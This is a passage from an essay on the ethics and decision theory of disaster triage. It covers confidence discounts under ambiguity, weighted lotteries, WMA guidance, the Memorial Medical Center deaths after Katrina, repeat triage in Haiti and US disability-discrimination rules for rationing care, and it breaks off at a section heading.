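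Brian Hill argues in *Confidence and decision* (2013) that the confidence a decision requires depends on what is at stake. He imagines a regional governor who approves a factory because experts put the chance of its fumes reaching nearby farmland at no more than about 1 in 100,000. The project falls through, and the governor considers growing genetically modified maize on the site instead. The chance of pollen reaching the farmland is the same, since it depends on the same weather, but the possible gain and the possible damage are both a thousand times larger. Both projects pass an expected-value test. The governor still hesitates over the maize, and Hill considers this reasonable because someone can trust an estimate enough for one decision but not enough for a more serious one.

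Hill shows the effect with an urn of a million red and blue balls. The governor knows for certain that at most 10,000 are red, and advisers who have not counted them estimate that at most ten are. One bet wins $10,000 if a blue ball is drawn and loses $1 million if a red one is. By the advisers' estimate, the bet is worth at least $9,989.90, so the governor accepts. A bet a thousand times larger could lose $1 billion, and for those stakes the governor relies only on what is certain. The chance of red could then be as high as 1%, which would make the bet worth −$100,000, so the governor declines. Maxmin with a single set of probabilities cannot produce both answers, because multiplying every gain and loss by a thousand does not change how it ranks the options.

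In the version of the rule that Hill works out in detail, the value of an option is

V(f) = min E_p[u(f)], taken over all p in D(σ(f)).

The stakes of an option, σ(f), are higher the worse its worst possible outcome is. D assigns a set of probabilities to each level of stakes, with larger sets for higher stakes. Suppose the team's range for A is 0.45 to 0.55 at a modest level of confidence and 0.1 to 0.9 at a high one, while B's stays close to 0.4 at both. Choosing either patient could end in two deaths, so the stakes are the same. If a modest level of confidence is enough, the team chooses A, because A's lowest probability is 0.45 and B's is about 0.4. If the team requires a high level, it chooses B, because A's lowest probability falls to 0.1. Under Hill's formula, the team decides how much confidence a decision about a life requires.

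### Prudence, accountability and disappointment

The argument from prudence for a discount is weaker than it sounds for a single patient. It holds that the value of treating B hardly depends on which estimate is correct, while treating A could turn out to achieve very little. But surgery raises B's chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.9, so of ten patients like B, five would live anyway, surgery would save four, and one would die despite it. Treating ten patients like A would save five on the best estimate. Treating either patient is therefore a gamble, and the odds that treatment saves B are better known but slightly worse.

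Ellsberg noted that this kind of prudence also steers people away from innovations and towards current practice, whose risks they think they know. He warned that this confidence may be self-deceptive. A team that discounts only the estimates it recognizes as doubtful will put too much trust in figures it has never questioned, possibly including B's 0.4.

Another argument is based on accountability. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, argue that without information any choice of starting probabilities is arbitrary, and that admitting this is more rational than pretending otherwise. They see rationality as a compromise between being consistent and being able to justify one's beliefs. A rescuer who treated B could show an inquiry the hospital records behind the 0.4, whereas one who treated A might have only a guess.

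That is a strong reason to report the whole range rather than only the 0.5, but a weaker reason to base the decision on the bottom of the range, because the 0.1 may be as much of a guess as the 0.5. Officials who adopt a discount also owe an explanation to the patients it leaves waiting, like A, and to their families. If the best estimates are about right on average, the discount will lead to more deaths overall.

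The third argument is that the highest estimates tend to be too high. Suppose surgery would add exactly 0.4 to the chance of survival of each of 100 casualties, but a hurried examination puts the figure at 0.6 for half of them and 0.2 for the rest. A team that treats the 50 with the higher estimates will expect to save 30 people but will save about 20. This can happen even if nobody is biased, because picking the highest estimates means picking many that are too high. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

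### Correcting an estimate without penalizing it

The usual statistical remedy is shrinkage, which moves each noisy estimate towards the average for similar patients. In a simple version, if x is the estimate for one patient and m is the average, the corrected figure is

m + k(x − m), where k = T/(T + N).

T is the variance of the true gains among similar patients, a measure of how much they differ, and N is the variance of the errors in the estimates. When the estimates are precise, N is small, so k is close to 1 and the correction barely changes them. If they are very noisy, k is close to 0 and the correction moves them almost all the way to the average. In the example with 100 casualties, the true gains did not differ, so k is 0 and every estimate becomes 0.4.

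Shrinkage can change who comes first even when the decision-maker is not averse to ambiguity. Suppose A's 0.5 is a raw estimate from a hurried examination, patients with similar crush injuries gain 0.2 on average, and k is 0.5. The corrected estimate is 0.35, so B comes first on ordinary expected value. If similar patients gain 0.6 on average instead, the corrected estimate is 0.55, and A's lead grows.

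Shrinkage raises below-average estimates, which a penalty for doubt can never do. With an average of 0.3 and k again at 0.5, an estimate of 0.1 becomes 0.2, which could matter a great deal to a patient whom a rescuer was about to class as expectant. If m, T and N are right, the corrected estimates are right on average, even for the patients ranked highest. Subtracting more for doubt makes them too low on average.

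So the team first has to know whether the 0.5 is a raw estimate or a corrected one. If it began as 0.7 and the team has already corrected it towards an average of 0.3, the tendency to disappoint is no reason to lower it further. Any additional discount has to be justified by prudence or accountability.

Choosing the average is difficult. Patients with crush injuries might gain 0.2 in general but 0.5 if rescuers reached them within a few hours, and nobody may know how long A was trapped. If there are no useful records for patients like A, the statistician has to invent an average, which is the kind of arbitrary starting point that Gilboa and colleagues object to. Shrinkage is therefore a much better remedy for optimistic estimates when there are data about similar people.

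### Changed plans and unwelcome tests

Discounting for ambiguity can also make a person's choices inconsistent over time. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behavior that most economists would call absurd, such as basing decisions on money already spent and preferring not to learn useful information.

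The three-color urn has a medical equivalent. Suppose a patient has breathed gas from one of 90 canisters. Thirty held poison 1, and the other 60 held poison 2 or poison 3 in an unknown proportion. The first of two antidotes always works against poisons 1 and 3, the second always works against poisons 2 and 3, and the patient can have only one. The second antidote has a known 2/3 chance of working, while the first has a chance between 1/3 and 1. A team that follows maxmin prefers the second.

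Now suppose a free, instant test can show whether the gas is poison 3. If it is, either antidote works. If it isn't, the first antidote's chance of working is between 1/3 and 1 and the second's is between 0 and 2/3, so the same rule favors the first. But giving the first antidote whenever the test rules out poison 3 amounts to choosing it from the start, an option the team had ranked lower. A team that foresees this will refuse the test to avoid changing its mind.

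A team that maximizes expected value never has this problem. If it considers poisons 2 and 3 equally likely, the two antidotes are equally good both before and after the test, so the result does no harm. In general, free information cannot make such a team's plans worse by its own estimates, because the team can always keep its original plan. Triage depends on reassessment, so a rule that can give a team a reason to refuse a free test has a serious flaw.

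One way out is to make a plan in advance and keep to it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that the plan may depend on irrelevant past costs. With Ellsberg's colors, suppose a bettor can first buy a ticket that pays $100 if the ball is yellow. The ball turns out not to be yellow, and the bettor must choose between red and black. Bettors who keep to the plan will bet on black if they bought the ticket and on red if they didn't, although the ticket is now worthless.

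Defenders also reply that, with some sets of probabilities, maxmin plans stay consistent as long as everyone knows in advance the order in which information will arrive. That condition is hard to meet at a collapsed building. Another reply comes from *Updating Confidence in Beliefs* (Hill, 2019), which proposes that people who learn something new should keep the beliefs they are more confident in and give up only those they are less confident in. This gives a team a principled way to revise its estimates, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein said the ambiguity models lacked, but the revision can still overturn an earlier plan.

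Al-Najjar and Weinstein think Ellsberg's choices come from a habit of avoiding bets with unknown odds. The habit is sensible when an opponent can influence the odds, as a dishonest bookmaker can, but people also apply it to an urn that nobody has rigged. If that is right, such caution is misplaced for A, because nobody arranged A's injuries to mislead the team. It would make more sense in an aid program where applicants or agencies could exaggerate the figures.

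### Wanting to be sure of one's own impact

A confidence discount usually applies to the difference the helper makes, which is not the same as the welfare of the people who need help. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) shows that someone averse to risk about their own impact can choose an option that is worse for the world.

One of their examples has a simple medical version. A patient has one of two equally likely conditions. Without treatment, the patient will live ten more years with the first condition and die at once with the second. The doctor can choose between two treatments:

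| | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 10 years | 0 years |
| Treatment 1 | 20 years | 10 years |
| Treatment 2 | 10 years | 21 years |

A patient is equally likely to have either of two conditions. Untreated, they would die immediately from the first but live ten more years with the second. Treatment 1 adds ten years in either case, while treatment 2 adds 21 years for the first condition and nothing for the second. A doctor who badly wants to be sure of making a difference will choose treatment 1, which gives the patient an even chance of living 10 or 20 more years. Treatment 2 gives an even chance of 10 or 21, which is better however much the patient dislikes risk, so the doctor's caution leaves the only person affected worse off.

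The problem also arises when several people each try to avoid the risk that their own choice will do no good. Greaves and colleagues imagine two donors, Rio and Renzo. Each can choose a safe project that saves two lives but does a small amount of harm, or a risky one that saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects will succeed. If both donors choose the risky project, they are therefore certain to save four lives. If both choose the safe one, they also save four lives but cause the harm twice.

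Greaves and colleagues find the same pattern with ambiguity. Suppose two rescue teams each have a patient poisoned by the same unidentified gas, which is one of two types. The first patient can tolerate only drug 1, which adds 0.9 to the chance of survival if the gas is the first type and 0.1 if it is the second. The other patient can tolerate only drug 2, which adds 0.1 if the gas is the first type and 0.9 if it is the second. Each team could instead treat someone like B and add 0.4. Under maxmin, both teams choose the patient like B, and together they add 0.8 expected lives. If both treated their poisoned patients, they would add 1.0 whichever gas it was, because the uncertainty each team is avoiding cancels out when the results are added together.

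A team that is cautious about the total number of survivors will not always discount A. It depends on what the team doesn't know. Suppose A's chance without treatment is known to be 0.05, and treatment would raise it to somewhere between 0.15 and 0.95. Or suppose A's chance with treatment is known to be 0.95, and it is A's chance without treatment that is unclear, somewhere between 0.05 and 0.85. Treatment adds between 0.1 and 0.9 in both cases. B's chance is 0.9 with help and 0.5 without it, which gives these totals for the two patients:

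| What is unknown | Expected survivors if the team helps A | Expected survivors if the team helps B | Better worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's chance with treatment | 0.65 to 1.45 | 0.95 | Help B |
| A's chance without treatment | 1.45 | 0.95 to 1.75 | Help A |

In the second case, leaving A untreated is the riskier choice. A rule based only on the range of the added chance would discount A equally in both cases. Although meant as caution, the discount would expose the two patients to a worse outcome in the second case.

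Greaves and colleagues argue that aversion to risk about one's own impact cannot come from pure benevolence, meaning a concern only that things go better. They do not say that wanting to make a difference is always wrong, since someone may want it because it makes their own life more meaningful. But a public rescue service exists for the people it serves, so its wish to be sure of its own results is a poor reason to leave A waiting.

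### The same choice a thousand times

Suppose rescue teams face the choice between a patient like A and a patient like B in 1,000 cases, spread over many incidents. For simplicity, suppose each A's true gain is either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal probability. It then matters whether the errors in the 1,000 estimates are independent or shared.

| Errors in the estimates for A | Lives saved by always favoring A | Lives saved by always favoring B |
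|---|---|---|
| Independent | About 500 | About 400 |
| One shared error, estimates too high | About 100 | About 400 |
| One shared error, estimates too low | About 900 | About 400 |

If the errors are independent, they largely cancel out over 1,000 choices. One team may overestimate the benefit because it misses an internal injury, while another underestimates it because its patient was trapped for less time than it thought. Favoring A each time would save between about 470 and 530 people in 95% of such series. A confidence discount heavy enough to put B first each time would save about 100 fewer people on average and would almost never save more.

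A shared error does not cancel out. For instance, every team might rely on the same survival curve, which might exaggerate how much surgery helps people after hours under rubble. Favoring A then saves either about 100 people or about 900. If both are equally likely, the average is still 500, so A has the higher expected value. But the policy is now one large gamble, and the argument from prudence is much stronger than it was for a single patient. Under maxmin, B is better because its worst case is 400 people saved, compared with 100 for A. The weighted rule again favors B when w exceeds 0.625.

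Officials who set a policy for 1,000 choices can also divide them between A and B, even if they would learn nothing from the early results. If φ is the square root, always favoring A and always favoring B tie, as they did for one patient. Favoring A in about 530 cases and B in the other 470 scores higher than either. This split would save about 240 people if the estimates for A were too high and about 670 if they were too low.

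Real errors usually mix the two kinds. If the shared part could lower the average gain for patients like A from 0.5 to 0.4 at worst, favoring A would still save about as many people as favoring B, however wide the range for each individual. If the shared part could lower the average to 0.2, favoring A might save only 200. The width of one patient's range is therefore a poor guide to how cautious the policy should be.

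Hill's principle fits this better than a fixed discount does. A team deciding about one patient might reasonably rely on an estimate that a health ministry should not build into a national rule, because a national rule could do much more harm. The ministry should apply its higher standard to the average gain across all such patients. If the errors are independent, it can be confident that this average is close to 0.5, even though nobody is confident about the gain for any one patient.

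Triage estimates can share errors. Three of the models in the previous section rely on survival estimates from the same 11 experts, and the SOFA score overestimated the risk of death for Black patients as a group. When researchers know the direction of such an error, they can correct it without a penalty for doubt. A shared error that nobody has found yet is harder to deal with, and a single scoring system is more likely to produce one than many teams judging separately. A discount based on each patient's range would not reflect that difference, since A's range is 0.1 to 0.9 either way.

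## What are people with poor chances owed?

Treating the patients who gain most saves the most people on average, but those left waiting may still have a fair complaint. Medical codes allow a disaster team to set aside people it probably cannot save, provided it relieves their pain and reassesses them when conditions change. Philosophers disagree about whether the team also owes them some chance of treatment.

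Dan Brock, Frances Kamm and Norman Daniels have discussed this as a conflict between fair chances and best outcomes. Two choices at the collapsed building show why the size of the difference in benefit matters. In the first, treatment would raise casualty A's chance of survival by 0.5 and casualty B's by 0.4. The second is between B and the casualty with a crushing head injury, whose chance surgery would raise by only 0.04. For now, we can assume that all three estimates are right on average.

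### Saving the most people

The case for saving the most people is that each life counts equally, so saving two people is better than saving one. *Triage in Medicine, Part II* (Moskop and Iserson, 2007) describes the utilitarian version, in which the right action is the one with the greatest net benefit, counting everyone's interests. On this view, the casualty with the head injury matters as much as B, but surgery would help them less.

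Kamm reaches a similar conclusion from what rescuers owe to each person who asks for help. As Moskop and Iserson report the argument, a team in a severe shortage can save some people only by letting others die, so it should honor as many requests as it can.

People might also agree to this rule before they know who will be hurt. Suppose you are equally likely to end up as A or as B. Your added chance of survival is 0.25 if the team always treats the person who gains more, and 0.225 if it tosses a coin. If you are equally likely to be B or the person with the head injury, the figures are 0.2 and 0.11. The ethicist Gerald Winslow made a similar argument using the theory of John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Winslow thought they would want to lower their risk of death, so they would favor patients whom a team can save without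 using a disproportionate share of its resources.

Moskop and Iserson doubt that Rawls's theory supports this. Rawls meant it for the basic structure of a society, and one of its principles favors whatever most benefits the worst-off. In a disaster the worst-off are arguably the most severely injured, so the principle could put the person with the head injury first even though more people would die overall. The argument is also weaker for someone who already has a serious lung disease, because that person knows before any disaster that they are more likely than others to have to wait.

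Critics also ask why surgeons may not kill a healthy person and give the organs to several patients, if a team may let one person die to save several. The usual reply is that leaving someone untreated is different from attacking them. This reply works for a patient who never had a ventilator, but it is harder to apply when the team takes a patient's ventilator away, a choice that doctors faced in Haiti.

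### Equal chances

In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), the philosopher John Taurek imagined having a drug that could save either one person, who needs all of it, or five others, who need a fifth each. Most people would save the five. Taurek would toss a coin, which gives each of the six an even chance of survival.

Taurek's reason is that each of them could lose the same thing, their own life, and each could reasonably want to be the one who lives. Adding up losses makes sense when choosing which possessions to rescue from a fire, but Taurek denied that it makes sense for people, because each life is equally valuable to the person living it.

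Everyone who gets Taurek's drug survives, so an equal chance of the drug is also an equal chance of being saved. In triage, treatment helps some patients more than others. A coin toss between A and B gives A an added chance of survival of 0.25 and B one of 0.2. To make those equal, the team would have to favor B, whom it is less likely to save, by five to four. Between B and the person with the head injury, it would have to operate on the person with the head injury ten times out of eleven. Over 1,000 such choices, surgery would save about 73 people, compared with 400 if the team always operated on B. Giving each patient an equal chance of treatment would save many more than 73, but it isn't quite the equal chance of being saved that Taurek argues for.

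Moskop and Iserson suggest that a triage system based on Taurek's view would treat savable patients in order of arrival, however many resources each one needed. But order of arrival depends on whom rescuers reach first and who lives near a hospital, so it is not random. *Lottery or Triage?*, a study of public preferences, cites arguments that lotteries are fairer because treating people in order of arrival tends to worsen existing health differences.

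### Lotteries weighted by claims

The philosopher John Broome agrees with Taurek that fairness can require a lottery, but would not always give everyone the same odds. Vredenburgh (2025) explains and extends Broome's theory in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*. In this theory, a claim is a reason to give a person something because it is owed to them, and fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When people with claims compete for something indivisible, such as an operation, each should have a chance of getting it in proportion to the strength of their claim.

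Broome's main example is a mission that will probably kill whoever goes on it. One candidate has special talents that would make the mission more likely to succeed, but not make them more likely to survive. Sending that person may be best overall, but it seems unfair to them, since their claim to stay behind is as good as anyone's. Broome concludes that a lottery would be fairer. Other reasons may outweigh fairness, and Vredenburgh thinks they plausibly do in this case.

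If added chance measures the strength of a claim, a weighted lottery between A and B gives A five chances in nine and B four. A lottery between B and the person with the head injury gives B ten chances in eleven. But Vredenburgh says claims can rest on need as well as benefit. If danger measures need, the person with the head injury (0.98) has almost twice as strong a claim as B (0.5), and should get about two chances in three. Anyone who proposes a weighted lottery for triage therefore has to decide what the weights should measure.

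Another compromise is to ignore small differences. *Resource Allocation After a Nuclear Detonation Incident* (Caro, DeRenzo and colleagues, 2011) gives doctors ethical guidance for the first days after a nuclear explosion. It advises them not to reorder a queue over small differences in need, and to use order of arrival or a lottery for patients with equally high need and equal prospects. If we extend this advice to small differences in added chance and count 0.1 as small, the team tosses a coin between A and B but always treats B ahead of the person with the head injury.

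The table shows how many people treatment would save in 1,000 choices of each kind. It assumes that A is very unlikely to survive without help, and so is in more danger than B.

| Rule | A (0.5) or B (0.4) | B (0.4) or head injury (0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| Treat whoever gains more | 500 | 400 |
| Treat whoever is in more danger | 500 | 40 |
| Toss a coin | 450 | 220 |
| Weight a lottery by added chance | 456 | 367 |
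| Weight a lottery by danger | not calculated | 162 |
| Toss a coin only when the gap is small | 450 | 400 |

People with poorer chances gain far more from the lottery weighted by added chance when the gap is small, although it leads to slightly more extra deaths overall (44, compared with 33 when the gap is large). When the gap is small, treatment saves about 178 of the 444 people like B who receive it, while about 222 people like A die who would otherwise have lived. When the gap is large, surgery saves about four of the about 91 people with head injuries who receive it, while about 36 people like B die who would otherwise have lived. The lottery is therefore easier to defend between A and B, where the people it favors have a real prospect of living. It also limits the damage from a shared error in that case, because it divides treatment in nearly the same proportions as the split described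 in the previous section.

Most philosophers who write about lotteries would use them only to break ties. Brad Hooker imagines that you need a medicine to save your life and someone else needs it to save a little finger. Even a lottery that gave you 999 chances in 1,000 would risk your life pointlessly. The example is less convincing against lotteries in triage, where both patients could die. Fumagalli (2021), in *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources*, argues that the case for lotteries justifies them less often than their defenders think, and that decision-makers should usually treat the people with the strongest claims.

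Vredenburgh's argument counts against cutoffs even if a team rejects lotteries. A cutoff treats claims fairly only if everyone above it has an equally strong claim and everyone below it has none. If the cutoff is an added chance of survival of 0.2, someone at 0.21 can have surgery and someone at 0.19 cannot, although no estimate made at a disaster site is that precise. Vredenburgh is mainly concerned with algorithms because many institutions may use similar ones, and the same person could then fall below the cutoff at every institution they apply to.

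### Fairness when the estimate is doubtful

Caro and colleagues accept that fairness may lead to more deaths. They would pursue efficiency only as far as fairness permits, because patients have to trust doctors and the public has to trust the government. They also argue that the exact number of lives lost may be "psychologically invisible" after such a disaster, while people will remember whether doctors shared care fairly. That is a weak argument for accepting more deaths, since a death nobody can trace to a policy is still a loss to the person and their family. Their argument about trust is stronger, because people who expect unfair treatment may avoid the hospital or try to force their way in.

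Their advice is that a doctor who is very unsure whether treatment will work should err in favor of treating, which is the opposite of a confidence discount. The wide range for casualty A would be a reason to keep A in the queue for surgery, but not to put A ahead of B, because patients classed as immediate must still share resources or wait their turn.

Caro and colleagues are also reluctant to consider how many resources each patient needs. A doctor would have to know what supplies are coming, what this patient will use and who else is waiting, which is unlikely in the first days after a nuclear explosion. In the models of treatment order discussed earlier, putting quick operations first saves more people if the doctor has that information. A doctor who guesses may treat similar patients differently without saving more people.

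### What the World Medical Association allows

The World Medical Association, an international federation of medical associations, has long accepted that doctors may set some patients aside in a disaster. Its *Statement on Medical Ethics in the Event of Disasters* (2006) called these patients "beyond emergency care". They included people with burns or radiation injuries too severe to survive in the circumstances. They also included people who needed a delicate operation that would take too long, even though a surgeon could have saved some of them.

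The revised *Statement on Medical Ethics in the Event of Disasters* (2017) dropped that list but kept the principle. Doctors could withhold treatment to save as many people as possible, and doing so was not an "ethical or medical failure". But they had to show the patients they did not treat compassion, relieve their pain and, if possible, ask somebody to stay with them. They could consider only a patient's medical condition and likely response to treatment.

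In October 2023 the WMA withdrew that statement and adopted a broader one, the *Statement on Medical Ethics during Public Health Emergencies*. It allows doctors in extreme conditions to set some people aside when others are more likely to benefit or when more people can be saved. It requires triage to follow "open and defensible ethical principles" and adapt to rapid changes. It also gives everyone affected a right to know that such decisions are being made and what criteria they follow.

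The new statement lists duties to maximize health outcomes, respect everyone equally and distribute scarce resources fairly, but does not rank them, so a doctor choosing between A and B could cite it for either choice. It also no longer includes a provision for someone to stay with a dying patient, although it does include a general duty to reduce suffering.

### Abandonment and comfort care

Doctors normally promise to act in the interests of the patient in front of them. Moskop and Iserson call this fidelity and point out that triage largely disregards it, along with the patient's right to choose. A triage officer assigns people to categories without asking them and cannot promise to commit fully to any one of them. The expectant category is the hardest case, because people who came for help learn that the care will go to others.

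The main reply to the objection that triage abandons these patients is that they receive comfort care. Caro and colleagues use the acronym CARE for what doctors still owe a patient who will not get lifesaving treatment: comfort, assistance, relief of symptoms and an explanation. Doctors under pressure can easily leave out the explanation, but without it a conscious patient may not know why everyone is walking past, or that someone will come back.

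The reply depends on having the means to provide comfort. Caro and colleagues admit that their group had not worked out how to share painkillers that both surgical and dying patients need, or what to do when comfort care itself runs short. They suggest assigning comfort care to people who are not needed for lifesaving treatment. This helps if volunteers are available to sit with patients, but it doesn't solve a shortage of morphine.

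### Memorial Medical Center

Hurricane Katrina reached New Orleans in late August 2005, and floodwater soon surrounded Memorial Medical Center. Kipnis (2007), in *Forced Abandonment and Euthanasia*, describes a hospital without working elevators, running water, air conditioning or powered medical devices, where perhaps 2,000 people, including patients, were sheltering. Staff moved the patients they could to the roof of a parking garage to wait for helicopters, or to the second floor to wait for boats, but the sickest stayed behind. Early on Thursday, three days after the storm, the people still inside heard that no government rescue was coming.

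Moskop and Iserson report that after Hurricane Katrina, hospitals often evacuated patients who could walk first and patients who depended on intensive care last. This order gets the most people out quickly, and if rescue continues, the sickest wait only a few more hours. But if rescue slows or stops, the sickest are left in a failing building. Each hour without power or cooling makes them sicker and harder to move, which seems to confirm that they had little chance, even though their poor prognosis is now partly a result of being placed last.

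Some staff allegedly ended patients' lives before leaving. Louisiana's attorney general alleged homicide and ordered the arrest of a doctor and two nurses. A grand jury declined to indict the doctor in 2007, and nobody was convicted. Kipnis wrote before that decision and does not claim to know what happened. Kipnis asks whether such an act could ever be excusable, meaning that it may be wrong but nobody should blame or punish the person who did it.

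Kipnis argues that it could be, under three conditions. The building must have become so dangerous that staff no longer have a duty to stay, the patients must be expected to die with the care available, and moving them must be impossible. Staff then have to choose between leaving patients to die alone and killing them painlessly. Medical ethics forbids both, and Kipnis finds no accepted rule about which prohibition matters more. Punishment for the choice would also fall only on staff who stayed to the end, because colleagues who left early never had to make it.

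The argument is strongest for the wartime case that Kipnis takes from a British officer's memoir. During a retreat in Burma, a doctor expected 19 badly wounded men to die within two hours. Enemy soldiers were close, and carrying the men would have endangered 30 others who could still live. In a flooded hospital, two of Kipnis's conditions depend on a forecast that no help will arrive in time. At Memorial, the company that owned the hospital did send helicopters for the last survivors.

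Kipnis asks only that the forecast be reasonable. That may be enough to excuse an exhausted nurse, but it is a poor standard for a policy. A team can reverse a mistaken decision to set someone aside when a helicopter lands, but it cannot undo a killing. Hill argued that decisions in general call for more confidence when the stakes are higher. If so, ending a patient's life requires much more confidence than tagging the patient as expectant.

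### Patients already under care

After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, some medical teams' hardest choices were about patients they had already begun to treat. Some of the roughly 85 Massachusetts General Hospital volunteers who joined the relief effort later met to discuss these cases. *Repeat Triage in Disaster Relief* (Eyal, Firth and colleagues, 2012) uses "repeat triage" for choices between existing patients and people not yet under care.

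One case involved a child with an infected, open foot wound. Saving the foot might have taken hours of surgery while people with urgent injuries waited, and the child would then have needed close nursing that was hardly available. A second patient, who was newly paralyzed, occupied a bed that others needed but would almost certainly develop dangerous sores or infections after discharge. A third patient still needed a ventilator 14 hours after an operation. The hospital had one anesthesia machine and one anesthesiologist, so nobody else could have surgery while this patient used them.

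Eyal and colleagues argue for giving existing patients limited priority. Their practical reason is that doctors already know these patients and are usually a little surer of their prognosis. Replacing one patient with another also takes time. So even a team that cares only about the total number of lives saved may do better by keeping the existing patient.

Greater certainty does not by itself save more people, so this argument gives weaker support for a confidence discount than it seems to. Existing patients have an advantage because the team doesn't need time to examine them, and because a hurried estimate for a newcomer is more likely to need correcting. Greater certainty can also count against existing patients, since a day of observation may show that treatment isn't working. In the ventilator case, the hardest of the three choices, the team did not know the cause of the illness or how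 it would develop, so the argument from certainty hardly applied.

Eyal and colleagues' other reasons do not depend on prognosis. Existing patients have placed their trust in the team and usually arrived first. Withdrawing a patient's ventilator without consent to benefit someone else may count as active harm, whereas not offering one is an omission. Doctors may also feel that abandoning a patient violates their professional integrity, and teams forced to do so repeatedly may fall apart.

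These reasons have some weight, but they also favor whoever reached the hospital first. Eyal and colleagues therefore reject giving these patients absolute or very high priority. They would let large differences in need override the priority these patients do get, but do not say how large. Caro and colleagues, by contrast, would judge patients who were in hospital before a nuclear explosion by the same criteria as its victims. *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* notes that withdrawing intensive care in favor of a patient with a better prognosis is unlawful in several European countries, and that there is no international consensus on the question.

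### Quality of life and disability

A doctor who says treatment won't help may mean that the patient will die anyway, or that the life it would save is not worth living. Disabled people have good reason to fear the second meaning. *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024), a rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services, includes an account of a 25-year-old with a developmental disability whom doctors had referred to hospice. After a relative described a sudden change in the patient's behavior, a second opinion led surgeons to repair a shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. The patient recovered and lived for many more years.

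The rule applies Section 504, which bars disability discrimination by organizations that receive federal money, including hospitals that take Medicare or Medicaid. The rule forbids them to deny treatment because they think a disabled person's life is worth less or not worth living. They may refuse treatment that has no chance of achieving its physical purpose. If they rely on a less certain prognosis, HHS asks whether they would have demanded stronger evidence for a similar patient without a disability.

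HHS confirms that the law continues to apply when hospitals are rationing care. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many state plans excluded people with particular disabilities or gave them lower priority. HHS's explanation of the rule addresses several common practices:

| Practice in a crisis plan | HHS's position |
|---|---|
| Excluding everyone with a given disability | Prohibited unless treatment would be futile for all of them |
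| Lowering priority because of a disability unrelated to the emergency | Generally prohibited unless it would stop treatment from working or prevent survival to discharge or shortly afterwards |
| Lowering priority for a shorter long-term life expectancy due to disability | Prohibited |
| Lowering priority because a disabled patient may need more resources | Can be discrimination |
| Using a survival score that misreads a disability | Hospitals may have to adjust the score |

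The last row matters for the SOFA score, which includes the Glasgow Coma Scale. People who cannot speak intelligibly or move on command get a worse rating on that scale. Someone with cerebral palsy may have been unable to do either for years, but that doesn't help predict whether they will survive pneumonia. An unadjusted score would understate their chances and could lead a hospital to deny them a ventilator. This resembles the miscalibration by race described earlier, but here a doctor who knows the patient's usual condition can often correct it.

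HHS objects to holding long-term predictions against patients, partly because such predictions are "inherently uncertain" and have little to do with a temporary shortage. By similar reasoning, a confidence discount would be suspect if estimates for disabled patients were uncertain only because researchers had left people like them out of trials. Those patients would then get lower priority because of a gap in the research.

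The position on resources could conflict with the models that save the most lives. Those models rank a patient who needs longer on a ventilator below someone with the same added chance of survival, even if the extra time is needed because of a disability. HHS goes further for trial periods, in which hospitals see whether a patient improves on a ventilator. It says hospitals may have to give a disabled patient a longer trial, unless that would fundamentally alter the procedure. Another patient could die because of an extra day, and the rule does not set an exact limit.

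As of December 2026 these protections remain in force. A group of states challenged the 2024 rule, and on September 23, 2026, a federal judge struck down its provisions on serving disabled people in the community instead of in institutions. According to the advocacy group DREDF, which opposed the lawsuit, the order left the rest of the rule intact, but the court dismissed the states' other claims in a way that lets them refile. HHS's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) postponed deadlines for accessible websites and apps. Much of the detail about crisis plans is in HHS's explanation of the rule, which protects people less than the regulation itself does. In 2025 HHS declared that the explanation's passage on gender dysphoria had no legal force.

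Even a hospital that follows all of this will set aside more people from groups in worse health. Someone with untreated heart disease may be less likely to survive surgery, whatever the reason it went untreated, and an accurate estimate will reflect that. *Lottery or Triage?* mentions one response, a weighted lottery that gives people from more deprived groups better odds. It could offset some of the disadvantage, but if it often favored patients whose chances treatment would improve less, fewer people would survive. Correcting a biased score, by contrast, can both make triage fairer and save more people.

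### The burden on the person who sorts

A rescuer who tags someone expectant may wonder for years whether that person could have lived. Moskop and Iserson warn that triage officers who don't understand the reasons behind a system may hesitate, which is often worse than any of the available choices. They mention a START training manual's proposal to add a blue tag between immediate and delayed. Inexperienced rescuers could use it for people they thought they probably could not save. Those people would be treated after the immediate group but before the delayed one, so no rescuer would have to leave someone to die on a quick guess. Some delayed patients would wait longer as a result.

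Caro and colleagues expect doctors to feel less distress if they follow their usual standards of need and likely benefit than if they pursue only the largest number of survivors. They cite reports from recent disasters, but no comparison of doctors working under the two approaches. Eyal and colleagues recommend ethics committees and support groups, which let a team share responsibility. They also consider handing decisions to computers or independent teams. That could spare caregivers, but Eyal and colleagues warn that it might complicate the work and waste what caregivers know about their patients.

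Rules published in advance take some of the burden off individuals, if the public has had a say in them. Moskop and Iserson cite the ethicist Robert Veatch, who thought health professionals would tend to favor saving the most lives while the public would favor treating the sickest first. If Veatch was right, a plan written only by doctors could surprise the people it affects during a disaster.

Review after a decision is harder to arrange. Some commenters on the HHS rule wanted patients to have a right to a second opinion and to an appeal before an independent board that included disabled people. HHS called these ideas promising but did not require them. An appeal that takes a few hours could help someone waiting for a ventilator in a pandemic. At a collapsed building, a patient like B might die before the board met, so the only practical review is for another rescuer to come back and look.

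## What is lost when people are set aside because help is unlikely to work?

When a rescue team sets aside someone it could have saved, the most obvious loss is that person's life. A team or hospital that repeatedly makes this choice can also harm later patients. Because it never finds out how well treatment would have worked, its records may seem to confirm predictions that were too pessimistic, and it may see no reason to prepare better for the next such patient.

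Most of the evidence comes from intensive care, where doctors often withdraw life support from unconscious patients after a head injury, bleeding inside the brain or a cardiac arrest. As in triage, doctors limit treatment partly because they expect it to fail, and the patient then dies. These cases differ from triage because there is usually no shortage of beds, and families may agree to withdrawal because the patient would not have wanted to live with a severe disability.

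### Predictions that help to cause a death

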